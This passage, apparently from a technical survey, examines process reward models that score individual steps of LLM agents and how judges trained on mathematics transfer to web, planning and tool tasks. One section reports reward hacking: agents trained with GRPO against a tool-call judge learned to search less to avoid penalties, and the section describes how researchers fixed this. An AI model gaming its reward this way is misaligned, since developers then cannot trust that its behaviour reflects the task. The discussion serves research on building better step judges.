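$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t-\hat{Q}_t\big)^2 + \beta\big[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat{Q}_t-\hat{Q}_{t-1})\big]^2$$

In the widest search on WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent guided by this judge succeeded 76.0% of the time, compared with 54.5% for a judge trained on promise alone. On BabyAI, a grid world, the difference was only 0.7 points. Monte Carlo labels required 1.9 times as many sampled tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and produced slightly worse judges. Xi and colleagues trained and tested in the same three environments, so their results don't show whether judges transfer to a new one. *RLAnything* (2026), which trains an agent and a judge together, tests the judge on ALFWorld tasks outside the training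 distribution. The paper measures how well the judge agrees with a stronger language model about single steps and how well its predictions match the actual outcomes of the runs.

### Labels from experts and from outcomes

Some tasks have no automatic test of success. For these, Choudhury proposes InversePRM, which learns from demonstrations by treating an expert's steps as positive examples and the agent's own steps as negative ones. The judge's estimate that a step came from the expert is

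$$P(\text{expert}) = \sigma\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big)$$

where s′ is the history after the step and a′ is what the current agent would do next. Subtracting the next score isolates the value of the single step, while Q itself continues to estimate the value of everything still to come. The labels are unfair to an agent that takes the same good step as the expert, because that step then appears as both a positive and a negative example.

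After two rounds of InversePRM with 10,000 expert demonstrations, the agent solved 86.6% of the same 134 ALFWorld games. An agent that only imitated the demonstrations solved 63.4%, and the expert, itself a fine-tuned model, solved 91.0%. As with AgentPRM, this result is limited because the environment was familiar.

If outcomes are available, a developer can also derive step scores from them without labelling any steps. Starting from two copies of a language model, the developer trains one copy until the ratio of the probabilities the two give to a run predicts how well the run went. The score of a single step is then

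$$r_t = \beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}\big)$$

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained copy and the original give to the agent's action at that step, and β is a fixed scaling factor. This requires finished runs but no resets.

### Three familiar tasks and six new ones

Xia and colleagues compared a judge trained on tree-search labels, a judge derived from outcomes and a prompted judge, all using 8-billion-parameter models from the LLaMA-3 series. The training tasks were WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The researchers held out six other tasks. An 8-billion-parameter agent with no special training made five attempts at each task, and the judge chose one. The table gives average scores, mostly the percentage of a task completed. "One attempt" means a single run in which the agent always chose the most likely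 next word.

| Task | In training? | One attempt | Trained judge | Derived judge | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Yes | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| ALFWorld | Yes | 51.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 |
| SciWorld | Yes | 48.5 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| BabyAI | No | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | No | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| PDDL (planning games) | No | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
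| Maze | No | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| ToolQuery | No | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| ToolOperation | No | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |
| All, weighted by size | | 52.7 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 52.1 |

The trained judge, AgentRM, raised the overall score by 8.8 points. With each task weighted equally, the average gain was 9.7 points on the six tasks not in its training data and 7.6 on the three that were, so it seems to work in new environments.

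However, most of the gain on new tasks comes from Maze and BabyAI. The Maze scores are all multiples of 4, which suggests that there were only 25 mazes and that the 28-point gain amounts to seven mazes. Xia and colleagues point out that BabyAI resembles two of the training tasks. The average gain on the other four new tasks is 2.9 points.

On PDDL, all three judges did worse than a single attempt, perhaps because the five attempts were sampled randomly and were worse on average. The average score of the five attempts would be a fairer baseline, but the comparison doesn't include it. The trained judge improved as the number of attempts grew.

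AgentRM beat the prompted judge on eight of the nine tasks. The two models are the same size, so size can't explain this lead, though it might explain why GPT-5 beats a small PRM. The comparison doesn't include large prompted models, which might do better than AgentRM.

AgentRM may rely more on recognising sensible sequences of actions than on checking what happened. Removing both the agent's reasoning and the environment's responses from its training and test inputs lowered the overall score only from 61.5 to 58.3. A judge that relies mainly on the actions would probably miss many silent errors.

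Xia and colleagues also used AgentRM, without retraining it, to choose among runs by other agents. LLaMA-3-70B gained 12.6 points overall, but with tasks weighted equally, it gained an average of 19.1 points on the familiar tasks and 8.1 on the new ones. Qwen2.5-14B gained 7.2 points overall, but its ToolQuery score fell from 80.0 to 48.3, so a judge that helps one agent on a task can evidently do serious damage to another. The paper doesn't explain the drop.

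### From agent tasks back to mathematics

Xia and colleagues also tested transfer in the reverse direction, from agent tasks to mathematics and programming. When AgentRM chose among five solutions, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 81.1% to 79.1%. Accuracy rose from 48.4% to 49.2% on competition mathematics and from 13.3% to 13.9% on programming problems. The policy model solved the mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, so its solutions looked somewhat like agent runs.

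They conclude that the judge has learned reasoning abilities that both kinds of task share. But choosing solutions at random could also leave accuracy roughly unchanged, and majority voting over five solutions would often do better than a single attempt. The results therefore provide little evidence of useful transfer from agent tasks to mathematics. Running AgentRM on ProcessBench would be more informative.

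### A judge that discouraged tool calls

Labels can also come from a language model that reads the run. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 answer questions with a search engine and then grade each search. A search scored 1 if it was both necessary and well formulated, and 0 otherwise. Human graders checked 100 runs and found the labels 89% accurate on each criterion. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter step classifier on 10,000 runs.

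The judge chose among five attempts by a search agent. On HotpotQA, which supplied some of the training questions, it raised accuracy from 24.5% to 32.9%. The maximum possible was 37.5%, the share of questions on which at least one attempt was right. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was new to the judge, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 17.7%, with a maximum of 20.3%. The judge therefore achieved 64% of the possible gain on HotpotQA and 70% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It transferred well to new questions, but the search tool was the same. The score for a run also included the judge's estimate of whether the final answer was right, so the gain doesn't come from step judgments alone.

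Ma and colleagues saw reward hacking when they used the judge to train agents with GRPO, which compares several attempts at one task. Later searches tend to score lower because they build on earlier mistakes. For example, first, second and third searches might typically score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. If training compares every search with the overall average of 0.7, it penalizes an ordinary third search, and the agent can avoid the penalty by searching less.

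The solution was to compare each search only with others at the same position, such as third searches with third searches. Agents then made 2.72 searches per question instead of 2.36, and accuracy rose from 41.18% to 42.47%. The judge didn't need to change because the problem was in how training used its scores.

The labelling rule also affected how much agents searched. In another set of tests, agents rewarded only for well-formulated searches averaged 3.96 searches per question and scored 31.1%. Those rewarded only for necessary searches averaged 2.82 and scored 32.3%, and those rewarded for both averaged 2.75 and scored 34.9%. Agents rewarded using labels like Choudhury's, based on whether a search could eventually lead to the right answer, scored 31.9%, slightly below the 32.8% for agents given only outcome rewards.

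### Mathematics and planning together

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* provides the most direct test of retraining a mathematical judge. It combines mathematical step labels with about a million steps from 11 kinds of planning puzzle, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. A planning program that finds the shortest solution labels each action on five levels:

- 0 if the action is impossible
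- 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable
- 0.5 if it forces the agent to retrace its path
- 0.75 if it is valid but not part of a shortest plan
- 1 if it is part of a shortest plan

The researchers kept one navigation puzzle, Rooms, out of training. The table gives F1 for finding the first error. The first pair of rows shows an existing mathematical judge before and after further training on planning. The other pairs each compare a judge trained only on mathematics with one trained on both mathematics and planning.

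| Judge | ProcessBench | Familiar puzzles | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 44.0 | 17.3 |
| The same, trained further on planning | 73.6 | 92.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 60.6 | 54.6 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K and planning | 62.9 | 90.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd and planning | 44.0 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
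| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 46.9 | 50.2 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K and planning | 49.3 | 94.5 | 79.1 |

Further training on planning raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score on Rooms from 17.3 to 90.3 without reducing its score in mathematics. Before that training, it accepted every flawless Rooms solution but found the first error in only 9.5% of the flawed ones.

Rooms is a much easier test of transfer than a new website would be. As in the training puzzles, its steps came from text templates and the same program labelled them by the same rule, so the judge could learn the style of the text and the definition of an error from those puzzles. The puzzles also consist of written plans in a world with known rules, so they contain no surprising observations or missing facts.

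The five levels would be a poor standard for approving an agent's actions, because a harmless command that fails scores lower than one that makes the goal permanently unreachable. For example, an agent that deletes the only copy of a file would get a better label than one that mistypes the file's name.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, also take step labels from programs that can solve the task, but use them to train agents instead of judges. Agents trained on mathematics and three puzzle games did better on ALFWorld and WebShop, which were new to them, than agents trained on mathematics alone or with outcome rewards for the games. This is evidence that the agents' skills transfer, but the programs that supplied the rewards can judge only their own games.

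### Step scores without training a judge

A developer may be able to get step scores from existing models. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use the same probability ratio as the derived judge, but compare a publicly released model with the base version it was trained from. An action gets a higher score if reinforcement learning made it more likely. They prove that the ratio equals an action's progress, up to a constant factor, if the released model is the best possible solution to its training objective, which real models only approximate.

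They tested these scores by using them to choose among eight runs by each of two agents. The tasks covered tool calls, shopping, general office work and airline customer service. They also tested ThinkPRM-14B, the reasoning judge fine-tuned on mathematics. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Choice of run | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight runs | 33.1 | 54.7 |
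| One run, likeliest words | 33.4 | 54.6 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Probability ratio | 38.8 | 62.1 |

Overall, the mathematical judge barely beat picking a run at random. The probability ratio did better, but all its gains over a single run came from shopping and airline service, while it made no difference on tool calls and did slightly worse on the office tasks. Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining scores for each task, although they report that using the same rule for every task still beat the other methods.

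The method requires the word probabilities of both models, which rules out most commercial systems. A prompted commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted whether runs would succeed better than the ratio did for three of four agents in retail customer service, but worse for three of four in the airline tasks.

### Whether to retrain or start again

Anyone with a mathematical judge that still has to judge mathematics should consider training it further. The planning results show that a judge can learn a new kind of task without losing its old skill, at least when the training data is plentiful and accurately labelled.

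If a judge will be used only for agent work, its initial skill at mathematics seems to matter little. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the Math-Shepherd judge scored 73.5 and 30.4 on ProcessBench when trained without planning data, but 90.3 and 89.6 on Rooms when trained with it. Zeng and colleagues also found that skipping PRM800K did no harm outside mathematics. A general model is therefore the better starting point when the work depends on factual knowledge, long documents or unfamiliar tools. If there are few runs to judge, or the rules change often, prompting a large general model may be enough.

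A test with about 200 decisions from the developer's own agent could settle most of this. Each decision includes the history and two possible next actions, and a person marks the better one. In half the pairs, one action should be a mistake under any reasonable rule, such as using the wrong quarter's sales. In the other half, the better action should depend on the rule, as when a failed query reveals the right column names and a valid query reveals nothing. The developer then runs the judge trained on mathematics, its prompted base model and a large prompted model on the same pairs.

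| Result | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematical judge does well on both halves | None so far | Keep it, and check that it improves the choice of runs |
| It fails only on pairs that depend on the rule | Label shift | Relabel agent steps under the new rule and train it further |
| It fails on both halves, but the large model does well | Unfamiliar input or missing knowledge | Use the large model, or train a smaller general one on agent runs |
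| All the judges fail, but people who can open the files do well | Missing facts | Give the judge access to the environment |

If exactly one of two judges is right on 60 of the 200 pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 4 percentage points, so only a lead of 8 points or more is good evidence that one judge is better.

If the choice is still unclear, the developer can train both the mathematical judge and a general model of the same size on the same few thousand agent steps. Xia and colleagues got more than half of AgentRM's overall gain from 4,000 labelled states. The final comparison should use a tool or website absent from the training data, because Li and colleagues' supervised tool-call judges improved on familiar benchmarks but got worse on others.

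Pairwise comparisons don't measure how often a judge flags good steps, so a judge that will approve actions one at a time should also score about 200 good steps from successful runs. If it flags none of them, its false-alarm rate on similar steps is probably below 1.5%.
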